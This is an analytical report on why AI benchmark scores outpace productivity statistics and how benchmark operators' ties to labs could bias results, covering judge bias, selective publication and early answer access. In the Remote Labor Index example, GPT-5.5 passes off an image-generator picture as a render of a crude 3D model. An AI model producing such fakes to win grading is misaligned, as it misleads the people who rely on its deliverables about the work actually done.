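US productivity grew at an annualised 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the highest rate since 2020, according to the revised release of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), dated 8 December. Businesses outside farming produced more without any increase in hours worked. The table compares this figure with preliminary estimates for three earlier quarters.

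| Quarter | Annualised growth in the quarter | Growth over the year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | 4.9% | 1.9% | Bureau of Labor Statistics, January 2026 |
| Fourth, 2025 | 2.8% | 2.8% | Bureau of Labor Statistics, March 2026 |
| Second, 2026 | 1.4% | 2.2% | Bureau of Labor Statistics, August 2026 |
| Third, 2026 | 4.9% | 2.4% | Bureau of Labor Statistics, December 2026 |

A single quarter's figure is very weak evidence of AI's effect, because it fluctuates for other reasons. It fell from 4.9 percent to 1.4 percent and rose back within a year. The yearly rate is steadier, and it did not clearly accelerate while GDPval's top score nearly doubled.

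An effect the size of the one in the GDPval example would be hard to see in productivity statistics anyway. The first estimates of US productivity growth for the third quarter of 2026 were 3.6 percent annualised (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026) and 2.1 percent over the year (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). The revision added 0.3 points to the yearly figure, as much as nearly doubling GDPval scores would add if 16 percent of the workers used AI.

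Workers' own reports imply a somewhat larger effect. In OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI 2025 report* (2025), employees at its business customers said that AI saved them 40 to 60 minutes a day. If 16 percent of the workforce saves 50 minutes of an eight-hour day, the savings equal 1.7 percent of all working time. Over three years, that would add a bit more than half a point a year to productivity growth if firms turned all the saved time into output. The real number is probably smaller, because METR's first trial showed how far people can overestimate such savings.

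Faster US productivity growth since late 2019 is weak evidence that AI has raised productivity. Productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year over that period, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle, but the current cycle began three years before ChatGPT came out and includes the pandemic. The recent rate is also close to the 2.2 percent average since 1947, so the slow growth of the 2010s may be the anomaly.

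The December release also shows that workers' share of output fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share has been drifting down since around 2000, long before software could write a price quote. The latest fall is therefore consistent with firms replacing paid labour with software, but it doesn't show that they are.

### Four explanations for the gap

AI's scores on professional tasks have risen fast, while profits and productivity have changed much less. This may be because the benchmarks are invalid, or because firms are slow to adopt AI and reorganise around it. Work that the benchmarks don't test may also be delaying the rest, or output may have risen in ways that the statistics miss. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

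| Explanation | Firms that use AI heavily | If scores stopped rising today |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid benchmarks | Gain little, whatever their model scores | Little would change |
| Slow adoption | Pull ahead of other firms in output per hour | Productivity would keep rising for years |
| Untested bottlenecks | Gain at first, then level off | Gains would depend on progress in the untested work |
| Mismeasured output | Gain more than official figures show | The hidden gains would stay hidden |

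The claim that the benchmarks are completely invalid is hard to defend. If the scores reflected only memorised answers and attractive slides, models should have made little progress on tests with private tasks and demanding human graders. But on the Remote Labor Index, which is such a test, the best model's score rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in 13 months. Better test conditions explain part of that rise, but surely not all of it.

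Benchmark scores may well track real progress while exaggerating how much of the work an employer could use. Hua found no detectable gain when programmers switched to higher-scoring models, although the study could have missed a gain of realistic size. OpenAI's correlation of 0.34 could come from a benchmark with some validity and a lot of noise, but the estimate is so uncertain that it could also come from a benchmark with no validity.

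There is good evidence that adoption is uneven. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks business customers each month by how much text the company's models generate per active user. In June, the top tenth of firms generated 8.3 times as much text per user as firms in the middle, up from 2.6 times in January. The gap was widest in information and technology, at 11.7 times, and narrowest in manufacturing, at 5.3.

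All of these firms could buy the same models, so benchmark scores can't explain the differences between them. Picking the heaviest users each month guarantees a gap between them and everyone else, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. But the heaviest users were picked the same way in January, so this doesn't explain why the gap tripled.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. Its active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest among people who aren't software developers. Since the start of the year, the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold. Almost everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, but use elsewhere is lower and more uneven.

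People are giving AI longer tasks as it gets better at them, as GDPval's designers would hope. But we still lack evidence that heavy users produce more. The median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as much AI text in June 2026 as in November 2025, but presumably did not finish 13 times as much legal work, since agents write a lot of text while planning, checking and starting over. Showing that slow adoption is the main obstacle would require comparing sales or finished projects per hour at the heaviest users and at ordinary firms, before and after they adopted AI.

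Reorganising also takes time before it raises productivity. A firm that spends six months connecting an agent to its price database and retraining its sales staff adds hours but no sales. If slow adoption is the explanation, some of the most serious users will therefore look less productive at first, which makes slow adoption hard to distinguish from invalid benchmarks over a year or two.

Bottlenecks limit gains in a way that simple arithmetic shows. If tasks like those in the benchmarks take up a share *f* of a job, and AI makes them *k* times as fast, the whole job becomes

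1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*)

times as fast. Suppose *f* is 30 percent. Doubling the speed of those tasks makes the job 1.18 times as fast. Making them ten times as fast gives only 1.37, and even if they took no time at all, the job could not get beyond 1.43. A benchmark that tests only the 30 percent could record spectacular progress while the account manager still spends most of the week on the phone to hospitals.

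The simulations by Wan and colleagues suggest that the most common reason for small time savings is that a task is physical. Other reasons are the need for live contact with people or constant monitoring, privacy rules, and work done in a company's own software. The last two are partly problems of adoption, because a firm can change its privacy policy or give an agent a login. But few benchmarks test live contact with people. If live contact is the main obstacle, the heaviest users' gains should level off even as scores on document tasks approach 100 percent.

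Mismeasurement is a problem in the market for AI itself. Statisticians measure growth in an industry's output by dividing its sales by a price index. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. The usual method, which tracks the price of the same model from month to month, showed prices falling about 10 percent a year. But this method misses the benefit of getting a better model for the same money. After adjusting for quality, Zhu found that prices fell about 52 percent a year.

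But AI services are still a small part of the economy. For every 0.1 percent of GDP spent on them, counting the missed price fall would add at most about 0.06 percentage points to yearly growth. It would add less if the buyers are other firms, because the statistics then understate those firms' inputs as well as AI companies' output, and the two errors cancel out in GDP. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling because newer models use more tokens for each task, so by that measure there may be no hidden gain.

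Zhu measured quality with benchmark scores. Leaving out the benchmarks that models may have seen in training barely changed the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two rankings. But it shifted the yearly price change by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the full quality-adjusted fall of 0.73. Benchmark scores can therefore be good enough for choosing a model and still give a badly wrong estimate of how fast the technology is improving, which growth forecasts need.

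Mismeasurement could be larger among AI's users. If a lawyer uses the saved time to write a better memo for the same fee, the client gains but GDP doesn't change. But McKinsey's 37 percent figure concerns company profits, which statistical agencies don't calculate, and it was flat too. METR and Merali timed people directly and found gains far below what the scores would suggest. Faulty price indexes can't explain any of these results. Slow adoption and untested bottlenecks fit them better, and measuring output per hour at firms that already use AI for everything they can would separate those two explanations.

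## Can the organisation that runs a benchmark favour a lab?

Comparing scores with productivity only makes sense if nobody has distorted the scores, and most of the organisations that publish them have a stake in the result. OpenAI runs GDPval and enters its own models in it. Other operators sell training data to AI developers, often called labs, or compete with them. A stake is a good reason to check a score, but it doesn't show that anyone distorted it. In the best-documented cases, the demonstrated effects are smaller than the suspected ones.

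### Who pays the operators

| Operator | Benchmark | Main sources of money | Relationship with labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GDPval | Its own AI products | Is a lab, and tests its own models |
| Mercor | APEX-Agents, GDPval extension | Experts' work and training data | Sells to labs |
| Surge AI | DAYJOB | Training data | Sells to labs |
| Scale AI | Remote Labor Index | Training data | Sells to labs, and Meta owns part of it |
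| Center for AI Safety | Remote Labor Index | Donations | Non-profit partner of Scale AI |
| Artificial Analysis | Its own version of GDPval | Subscriptions and custom testing | Sells to labs |
| SemiAnalysis | GDPx | Subscriptions and research | Gets its tasks from 14 data suppliers |
| Cognition | FrontierCode | Its coding agent, Devin | Uses labs' models and competes with their agents |
| Epoch AI | FrontierMath | Philanthropy and paid services | OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath |

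Meta bought about 49 percent of Scale AI in 2025. The Center for AI Safety leaves the human grading of the Remote Labor Index to Scale's staff, so Meta owns part of the company that grades its rivals. But Anthropic's models have had the highest scores for most of 2026, which suggests that the grading does not favour Meta.

Artificial Analysis sells to many labs. Its *Q3 2025 State of AI Highlights Report* (2025) invites readers to join "the world's leading AI labs" as subscribers, from $3,000 a quarter. It also advertises "AI Launch Support", which includes performance figures and independent validation for a product launch. Under the company's independence policy, in *Access the world's leading insights on AI*, providers can't pay for results, changes of method or a listing. A lab that dislikes its ranking can still cancel its subscription, but so can every rival that would lose from a favour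 to that lab. These pressures partly offset each other, which wouldn't happen if the operator had one dominant customer.

Epoch AI funds its public data from its own revenue and from philanthropy. Before it accepts a partner, it asks whether it will keep full editorial independence. It still accepted OpenAI as the main funder of FrontierMath, with consequences described below.

Some benchmark operators have more to gain from the level of the scores than from the ranking. OpenAI benefits if GDPval shows that AI in general is nearly as good as professionals, whichever model ranks first. Companies that sell training data benefit if models do badly, because low scores give labs a reason to buy more data. But designers with nothing to sell also look for hard tasks, since a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. Low scores on a data seller's benchmark are therefore not evidence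 that the company chose hard tasks to increase its sales.

An independent operator may also depend on tasks written by companies with a stake in the results. Three companies that sell AI products or data wrote the tests that make up a quarter of Artificial Analysis' current general index by weight, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Cognition's FrontierCode counts for 15 percent. Surge AI's GDP.pdf, which tests work with long professional documents, and a test from the software company Zapier count for 5 percent each.

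The results so far don't suggest that Surge favours one lab. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Surge's GDP.pdf benchmark in September with 33.2 percent, ahead of another OpenAI model and Claude Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). A Claude model came first on DAYJOB, another Surge benchmark. This is weak evidence because the two benchmarks cover different work, but a supplier favouring one customer would probably have done so on both.

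### Choosing the tasks

The organisation that runs a benchmark can change which lab comes first by choosing what to test, without altering any scores. On GDPx, three labs each lead in some domains. Kan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 did best in quantitative trading, hardware design and chip design. Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology and, narrowly, in software engineering. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in materials science and in AI research that helps to build better AI. A benchmark that tested only those last two domains would have put OpenAI first.

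How to treat refusals is a similar choice. Kan and colleagues publish a full ranking and another that leaves out the three domains where safety filters lower some models' scores. They think Gemini's lead in biology is probably due to weaker filters. The full ranking suits a buyer whose work would trigger the filters, and the reduced one suits someone comparing the models' abilities. An operator could defend using either ranking, but each helps different labs.

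OpenAI chose the tasks for GDPval, but its models did not come first. In the launch results from Patwardhan and colleagues, GPT-5 did best on plain-text deliverables, and Claude Opus 4.1 did best on every other file type. OpenAI could have come first by choosing mostly plain-text tasks, which would have been easy to justify for a test of language models.

OpenAI used its own models to screen the tasks that experts submitted. The models flagged tasks that seemed too simple, had missing files or didn't fit the occupation, and the experts could ignore the flags. If an expert rewrote a request because an OpenAI model had misinterpreted it, the new wording might suit OpenAI's models slightly better. Nobody has measured whether this happened, but researchers could check by comparing the models on the experts' first drafts and on the final versions.

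### Early access: OpenAI and FrontierMath

OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath is the best-documented case of a lab paying for a benchmark and seeing the answers, although FrontierMath tests advanced mathematics rather than office work. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25 percent of the problems, when other models scored under 2 percent. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had apparently told Epoch AI, which developed the benchmark, to keep the funding secret until the announcement. A contractor for Epoch then complained online that the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding.

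Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out Epoch's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was still finalising in January 2025. OpenAI gets only the questions for those 50. Epoch can test any model on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI could therefore decide whether its rivals got the same access.

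Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI as the funder. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but got permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. Epoch admits that its contract never stopped it from telling contributors that some AI company was paying. In its reply to the complaint, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, it added that it should have insisted in the contract on being open with the mathematicians. OpenAI staff said the company had not used the problems to develop o3.

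Suspicion grew in April 2025, when Epoch ran its own test of o3 and the model scored about 10 percent, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives possible reasons for such differences. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold or let the model compute for longer, and it tested the model on 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. With samples of that size, the 15-point gap between the two scores is too large to be chance.

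o3's low score in Epoch's test is evidence against the worst suspicion, that the model had memorised the solutions. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems in that test, so a model that had memorised them should have done well. This assumes that OpenAI released roughly the model it had tested in December. The more likely explanation for OpenAI's higher score is that it tested o3 under better conditions, which a lab can do on any benchmark, including one it has never paid for.

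The 50 problems with secret solutions offer a more direct check. If a model did much better on the other 250, that would suggest its developer had trained on the answers. However, the check can only detect a large advantage, because chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 13 points for a model that would be expected to solve 25 percent of each set.

It is well established that Epoch failed to disclose the funding and that OpenAI's score differed from Epoch's, but there is no good evidence that seeing the problems raised o3's score. OpenAI has more complete access to GDPval, because it owns all the tasks. It has published only a sixth of them, so outsiders would find it hard to interpret a high GPT score on the rest, which only OpenAI has been able to study.

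### Selective publication: the Chatbot Arena dispute

A lab can also appear stronger by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. The main dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into Elo-style ratings.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that a few labs had privately tested many unreleased models, including 27 that Meta tested before it released Llama 4. LMArena publishes ratings only for models that the public can use, but a lab can still test several versions privately and release the one that scores highest.

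The size of the benefit depends on how noisy the ratings are. Suppose a lab tests *N* versions that are all equally good. The highest rating will exceed their true rating by about

*c* × *s*,

where *s* is the standard error of a rating and *c* grows slowly with *N*, from about 1.5 for ten versions to 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. With 3,000 votes each against evenly matched opponents, *s* is about 6 Elo points, so the best of Meta's 27 versions would look about 13 points too good. With fewer votes, the error is larger.

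LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives a similar figure of about 11 points for 50 versions and 3,000 votes. LMArena says a claimed boost of more than 100 points came from a simulation in which Singh and colleagues chose the amount of variation arbitrarily. LMArena seems to be right about the size of the selection error. A lead of 11 points means winning about 51.6 percent of contests, and the error shrinks as people vote on the released model. The error matters mostly when the leading models are a few points apart, which is also when a lab most wants to claim first place.

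But the versions a lab tests differ in quality. LMArena argues that helping a lab find its best model is useful, and that any substantial gain has to come from real improvement. This is true of what the Arena measures, which is how often visitors prefer a model's answers. If visitors like long or flattering answers, a lab could use 27 trials to find the most flattering version. The rating would accurately reflect visitors' preferences but would be a poor guide to anything else.

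LMArena also denies giving anyone preferential treatment. It says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any lab could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. It promised that if a lab had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

The critics have an interest of their own, because several of them work for Cohere, a lab whose models rank below the leaders on the Arena. Singh and colleagues disclose this and say the study included Cohere's private tests. LMArena replies that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

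The two sides also disagree about access to the Arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 percent of it and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9 percent. LMArena objects that open models account for 40.9 percent. The figures differ mostly because Singh and colleagues count "open-weight" models separately. Anyone can download these models, but their makers keep the training data or code private. Singh and colleagues put their share at 29.7 percent, which brings the total for both groups to 38.6 percent, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena confirms that it shows the best models more often, to give visitors better answers, and says that the biggest labs often have several of them.

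More data could help a lab train for the test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Training on similar data can therefore more than double a score, even without access to the test questions. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show that scores on the Arena itself would rise as much.

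A lab could select versions in the same way on a professional-task benchmark. GDPval's 220 public tasks are free to use, so a lab can test 27 versions privately and report the best score. At a score of 85 percent, the standard error is about 2.4 points, so the best of 27 equally good versions could score up to five points too high. The actual error would be smaller, because versions of one model tend to fail the same tasks. Even two points would be enough to reorder the models on Mercor's GDPval leaderboard, where four of the five compared earlier were within 1.5 points of each other. Nobody has documented a lab doing this with GDPval.

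### Buying training data from the author of the test

Mercor, Surge and Scale all sell training material to labs and help run tests of the resulting models. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues discuss this conflict of interest for SEAL, another set of Scale leaderboards. They argue that a client could gain an artificial advantage if the training data and the tests share patterns. The people who write and grade the data may also bring the same preferences to both.

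A benchmark can favour a lab even if no test tasks leak. Suppose a lab buys 10,000 financial models from a supplier whose bankers always put their assumptions on the first sheet and end with a table of best and worst cases. The lab's AI model learns to do the same. When the supplier's bankers later write a benchmark, they award points for both features. The lab's score rises, and a rival trained on work by bankers with other habits scores lower for equally good work.

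Some of that gain may be real. If most employers want the assumptions on the first sheet, the client's model has become more useful. An outsider could check this by having people from another company grade the same files.

Mercor's extensions of public benchmarks offer a rough test of this suspicion. If a lab had bought similar tasks from Mercor, its models' scores should drop less than other labs' between the public tasks and Mercor's new ones. Mercor reports the following scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online.

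| Model | Lab | Public tasks | Mercor's extension | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 86.6% | 73.0% | 13.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | 89.4% | 63.2% | 26.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 88.5% | 60.5% | 28.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 83.3% | 47.2% | 36.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | 85.8% | 48.2% | 37.6 |

Sonnet 5.5's score drops far less than the other models' scores, but the drop for Opus 5.5, from the same lab, is twice as large as Sonnet's. The same happens on Mercor's extension of GDPval, where Claude Fable 5 loses 13 points and Claude Opus 4.8 loses 26. If Anthropic's purchases of Mercor's data explained the small drops, both of its models should have benefited, unless it used the data for only one of them. The table therefore gives little support to the idea that Mercor's customers have an advantage, but it doesn't rule that out, because the leaderboard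 doesn't show which labs buy from Mercor.

Mercor's own tests also have different winners. Meta's models hold the first two places on its test of single text replies, while Anthropic's hold the first two on its accounting and software tests. Mercor built the software test with Cognition, and a Claude model also came first on Cognition's own test, FrontierCode. Because Cognition helped build both, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent tests would be.

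Keeping tasks secret doesn't fully prevent labs from seeing them. Truong and colleagues point out that an operator that tests a model over the internet has to send the questions to the model's developer, who could record them. Scale tries to limit this on SEAL by excluding models that may already have seen the prompts. Labs could also record the private briefs of the Remote Labor Index when their models are tested on it. A lab with a long history of submissions could therefore know the tasks better than a newcomer, though nobody has shown that a lab has exploited this.

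### AI judges from competing labs

Many operators use AI models as judges, and these models come from labs that compete in the tests. Patwardhan and colleagues cite earlier research in which models often favoured their own answers. This problem does not affect GDPval's launch results, because OpenAI used human experts as judges.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash was both the judge and the top scorer on APEX-Agents in January 2026. It led GPT-5.2 by one percentage point, so even a very slight preference for its own answers could have decided first place. But the judge only checks specific rubric points, which leaves little room for such a preference. Grading the same answers with a judge from another lab would show whether Flash keeps its lead.

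OpenAI's AI judge agrees poorly with human experts on strong OpenAI models, which is consistent with self-preference but doesn't prove it. A judge that was too harsh on OpenAI's models would also disagree with people more often. Human experts also agree less with one another about strong models, because the choice is closer. To establish favouritism, OpenAI would have to report how often the judge picked a GPT deliverable that people had rejected, and how often it rejected one that people had picked.

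Artificial Analysis has tried to reduce the problem in GDPval-AA, its own version of GDPval. In February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, a single Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, compared the deliverables. The current version draws one judge for each comparison from a panel of three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It also randomises which deliverable the judge sees as A and which as B.

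A panel removes some of the bias, but it can still favour the labs that supply the judges. Suppose all models are equally good, but each judge picks its own lab's model 60 percent of the time. If OpenAI supplied the only judge, its model would lead every rival by 70 Elo points. With the panel, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models tie because their judges' preferences cancel out. But DeepSeek has no judge on the panel, so OpenAI's model wins 53.3 percent of its comparisons with a DeepSeek model and leads it by 23 points. The Google model is the only judge for tasks with audio or video files, so its full preference for its own lab's model would remain on those tasks.

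The 60 percent is invented, and the real figure may be much smaller. On a separate legal test, Artificial Analysis checked whether judges from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic favoured their own labs' models and found minimal bias. Judges in that test check whether a document meets specific requirements, while the judge in GDPval-AA chooses between whole deliverables, so the result may not carry over. An additional check for made-up facts uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, and one serious invention reduces the score for the whole task to zero, so bias in that check could matter more than bias in the panel.

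AI judges can also favour a model for reasons unrelated to its lab. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on four older systems. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8 percent, while human graders had given them 6.25 and 8.33 percent. The judge still ranked the two models correctly, but it reduced Opus 4.8's lead from 2.1 percentage points to 0.9.

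In one project, for example, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver a 3D model with realistic pictures of it. The 3D model was crude, and GPT-5.5 had made the attractive picture with an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges are still bad at using 3D software. A lab whose models produce convincing fakes would gain from this weakness even if the judge were a competitor's model.

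In June 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick raised similar doubts about GDPval-AA. He objected that it relied on AI judges and that the rating for humans was unclear, according to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026). His objection was that readers couldn't tell how far to trust the scores, which is a weaker charge than favouring a lab. At the time, GDPval-AA had the largest weight in Artificial Analysis' general index. The index no longer includes it, though the company still publishes the results separately.

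### Did OpenAI's own test favour OpenAI?

OpenAI ran the models in GDPval's launch results under unequal conditions. It gave its own models web search, a tool for running code and preinstalled software libraries, and ran Claude, Gemini and Grok through their makers' own apps. Patwardhan and colleagues give a reasonable explanation for this suspicious-looking difference. Anthropic had just added a feature for creating and analysing files to the Claude app, which handled files more reliably than Anthropic's API, so the app was probably the better choice for Claude.

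The set-up may have put Gemini and Grok at a disadvantage. Patwardhan and colleagues report that both could produce only plain-text documents in it, while many tasks ask for a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The graders' comments are consistent with this disadvantage.

| Failure, as a share of all samples | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out a requested deliverable | 1.4% | 1.8% | 7.8% | 6.0% |
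| Used the wrong format | 0.8% | 0.6% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| Total | 2.2% | 2.3% | 12.0% | 10.9% |

If better tools had fixed all these failures, and every repaired deliverable had then won or tied, Gemini's rate would have risen by 12 percentage points and Grok's by about 11. The true loss was probably much smaller, because models can ignore instructions even with the right tools. OpenAI says it used the apps to get the best performance from these models, because the alternative also had file problems. So the conditions may have hurt two of OpenAI's rivals, but there is no sign that OpenAI intended this.

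Differences in set-up can matter as much as differences between labs. The longer prompt that told GPT-5 to inspect its pages added five points, and more reasoning effort added up to 6.1. Claude led GPT-5 by about nine points. An operator could therefore close most of a gap like that, without breaking any rule, by carefully tuning its own model and running its rivals' models with default settings.

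Giving every model the same scaffold isn't necessarily fair either. Artificial Analysis runs all models in its own scaffold, Stirrup, which may suit some better than others. The Remote Labor Index now runs Claude models in Claude Code and OpenAI's models in Codex, so its scores partly reflect the quality of those products. One of its older scaffolds had models call Google's Veo 3 to make videos, so a Claude or GPT model could lose points for text that Veo had garbled.

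The grading of the launch results had some protection against favouritism, because none of the OpenAI researchers who wrote the paper graded deliverables and the graders' pay didn't depend on which model won. The blinding was weaker. OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Claude often wrote in the first person, so a grader who wanted to please OpenAI could have guessed which files to prefer. But OpenAI designed the test, chose the conditions, paid the graders and then published a result in which a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, came first. This is good evidence that OpenAI didn't rig the launch results, although it could still have helped its models by a few points.

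If OpenAI's and Artificial Analysis' results on the same 220 public tasks ranked models differently, that wouldn't prove bias, because the two versions of the benchmark differ in so many ways.

| | OpenAI's launch version | Artificial Analysis' current version |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | Human experts | One of three AI judges |
| Opponent | A professional's deliverable | Another model's deliverable |
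| Set-up | Tools for OpenAI's models, apps for the others | The same scaffold for all |
| Attempts per task | Three | One |
| Result | Win-or-tie rate | Elo rating |

The choice of opponent alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models do the same ten tasks, and a perfectly fair grader rates every deliverable and always gives the professional's work a 10.

| Tasks | Professional | Model A | Model B |
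|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 3 to 6 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| 7 to 10 | 10 | 4 | 9 |

Model A beats the professional on six tasks and model B on only two, so A is far ahead in OpenAI's version. When the models are compared directly, B wins on tasks 1, 2 and 7 to 10, so it beats A six to four. Both rankings are correct because they are based on different comparisons.

The published rankings have not clearly contradicted each other. In February 2026, the best score in OpenAI's version was 74 percent, for its own GPT-5.2 Pro, and GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had 71 percent. Artificial Analysis put Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.6 well above GPT-5.2. By March, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was first with 1,667 Elo points, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 1,633 and Opus 4.6 with 1,606, according to a saved copy of Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*. At those scores, GPT-5.4 would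 win about 55 percent of its comparisons with Sonnet 4.6. So an outside operator, probably still using a Google model as the judge, ranked an OpenAI model first.

The February results show how an operator could end up on top simply because it hasn't tested a rival's model. OpenAI had not published a score for Opus 4.6, and Brand and Burnham thought the model might have beaten 74 percent if OpenAI had tested it. Opus 4.6 was very new, so the missing score may have been a matter of timing, but OpenAI does decide which models its human experts grade.

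## What would make a benchmark's operator independent?

OpenAI recruited the people who wrote GDPval's tasks, paid for the work, ran the models, hired the graders and published the scores, so it can decide which models the experts grade. If different organisations did these jobs, each would have less power to bias the results.

| Job | How a biased party could tilt the result | Who could do it instead of a lab |
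|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks | Choose work that one lab's models do well | Employers and professionals, through several suppliers |
| Paying | Give more contracts to an operator that flatters the payer | Companies that buy AI, governments or a common fund |
| Running models | Tune one model and leave rivals on default settings | An outside operator, with advice from every lab |
| Grading | Prefer a style that the grader recognises | Professionals who don't know whose work they are judging |
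| Publishing | Leave out bad results or a rival's new model | An operator that needs no lab's permission |

Some of these jobs need independence more than others. Outsiders can read the published tasks and judge whether they favour anyone, and they can rerun the models. But they can't check a result that nobody published, so independence matters more in deciding what to publish.

### Who should write the tasks?

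*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of developing a test. A government body can write it alone, which keeps the test independent of the labs and allows the use of classified information, but is expensive and does little to build up other evaluators. The government body can also write the test with hired experts, which adds specialist knowledge but takes coordination. A government body or an AI company can instead give grants to third parties to work on their own. This lets several groups try unusual methods and repeat each other's work, but gives the funder less control over quality. Finally, an AI company can write the test itself, with great expertise and at low cost, but with a conflict of interest.

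Thurnherr and colleagues propose nine criteria for choosing among these routes, with safety tests in mind. The table applies most of them to a test like GDPval, so the right-hand column is a judgment.

| Criterion | For a test like GDPval |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | Essential, but accountants and lawyers have it, not labs |
| Sensitive information | Mostly clients' confidential files |
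| Urgency | Moderate, since a late result wastes money but endangers nobody |
| Incentives | Labs gain from high scores |
| Access to the model | An ordinary customer account is usually enough |
| Cost | High, because experts write and grade the tasks |
| Knowledge of testing methods | Helpful, and labs know their own models best |
| Ease of checking | Good if outsiders can see the tasks and deliverables |

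The choice then depends first on who can write the test, and second on which of them would be quick and independent enough. If a capable developer has a conflict of interest, Thurnherr and colleagues ask whether a public body would notice that the test didn't work, and how long that would take. They recommend that government write tests of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, since this can require classified information and deep access to the model. If the test covers only unclassified information, they would fund several outside groups and perhaps also require AI companies to write tests that others can check.

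A productivity benchmark needs neither classified information nor an unreleased model, so many organisations could write one. By this reasoning, it is acceptable for a lab to write the tasks if outsiders can check them. This supports GDPval's 220 public tasks, but not the 1,100 that only OpenAI has seen.

### What happens when the rated party pays

Credit ratings are a good test case for how payment affects independence, because the companies that receive them usually pay for them. A rating agency such as Moody's estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to buy the ratings, but Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. Between those changes, the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment systems.

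The economists Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared those ratings in 2012. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than Standard & Poor's. Once Standard & Poor's charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. It raised ratings on bonds where it had more to gain, such as those that brought larger fees. Standard & Poor's could have had other reasons to change its ratings in those years, but this pattern is hard to explain without the fees.

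The best-known failure of credit ratings came in the 2008 financial crisis. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Bad forecasts of house prices explain part of this. But a few banks also supplied most of the business of rating these securities, and they could get preliminary ratings from several agencies and then hire the most generous one.

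A lab could shop for scores in the same way, even if every operator were honest. Suppose three operators each test a model with a standard error of 2.4 points, roughly the standard error for a score of 85 percent on GDPval's public tasks. If their errors are independent and the lab quotes only the best score, that score will be about two points too high on average.

Benchmark operators have less reason than bond-rating agencies to favour one customer. Nobody loses much if an agency overrates another company's bonds, but a leaderboard that favours one lab pushes down its rivals, which may be customers too. Payment by labs is therefore more likely to inflate all models' scores, which suits every lab, than to change their order.

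Payment is also more dangerous for benchmarks than for credit ratings, because no event exposes a bad productivity score the way a default exposes a bad rating. If a firm gains less from AI than it hoped, it can't easily tell whether the score was wrong or its own staff used the model badly.

### What each safeguard prevents, and what it costs

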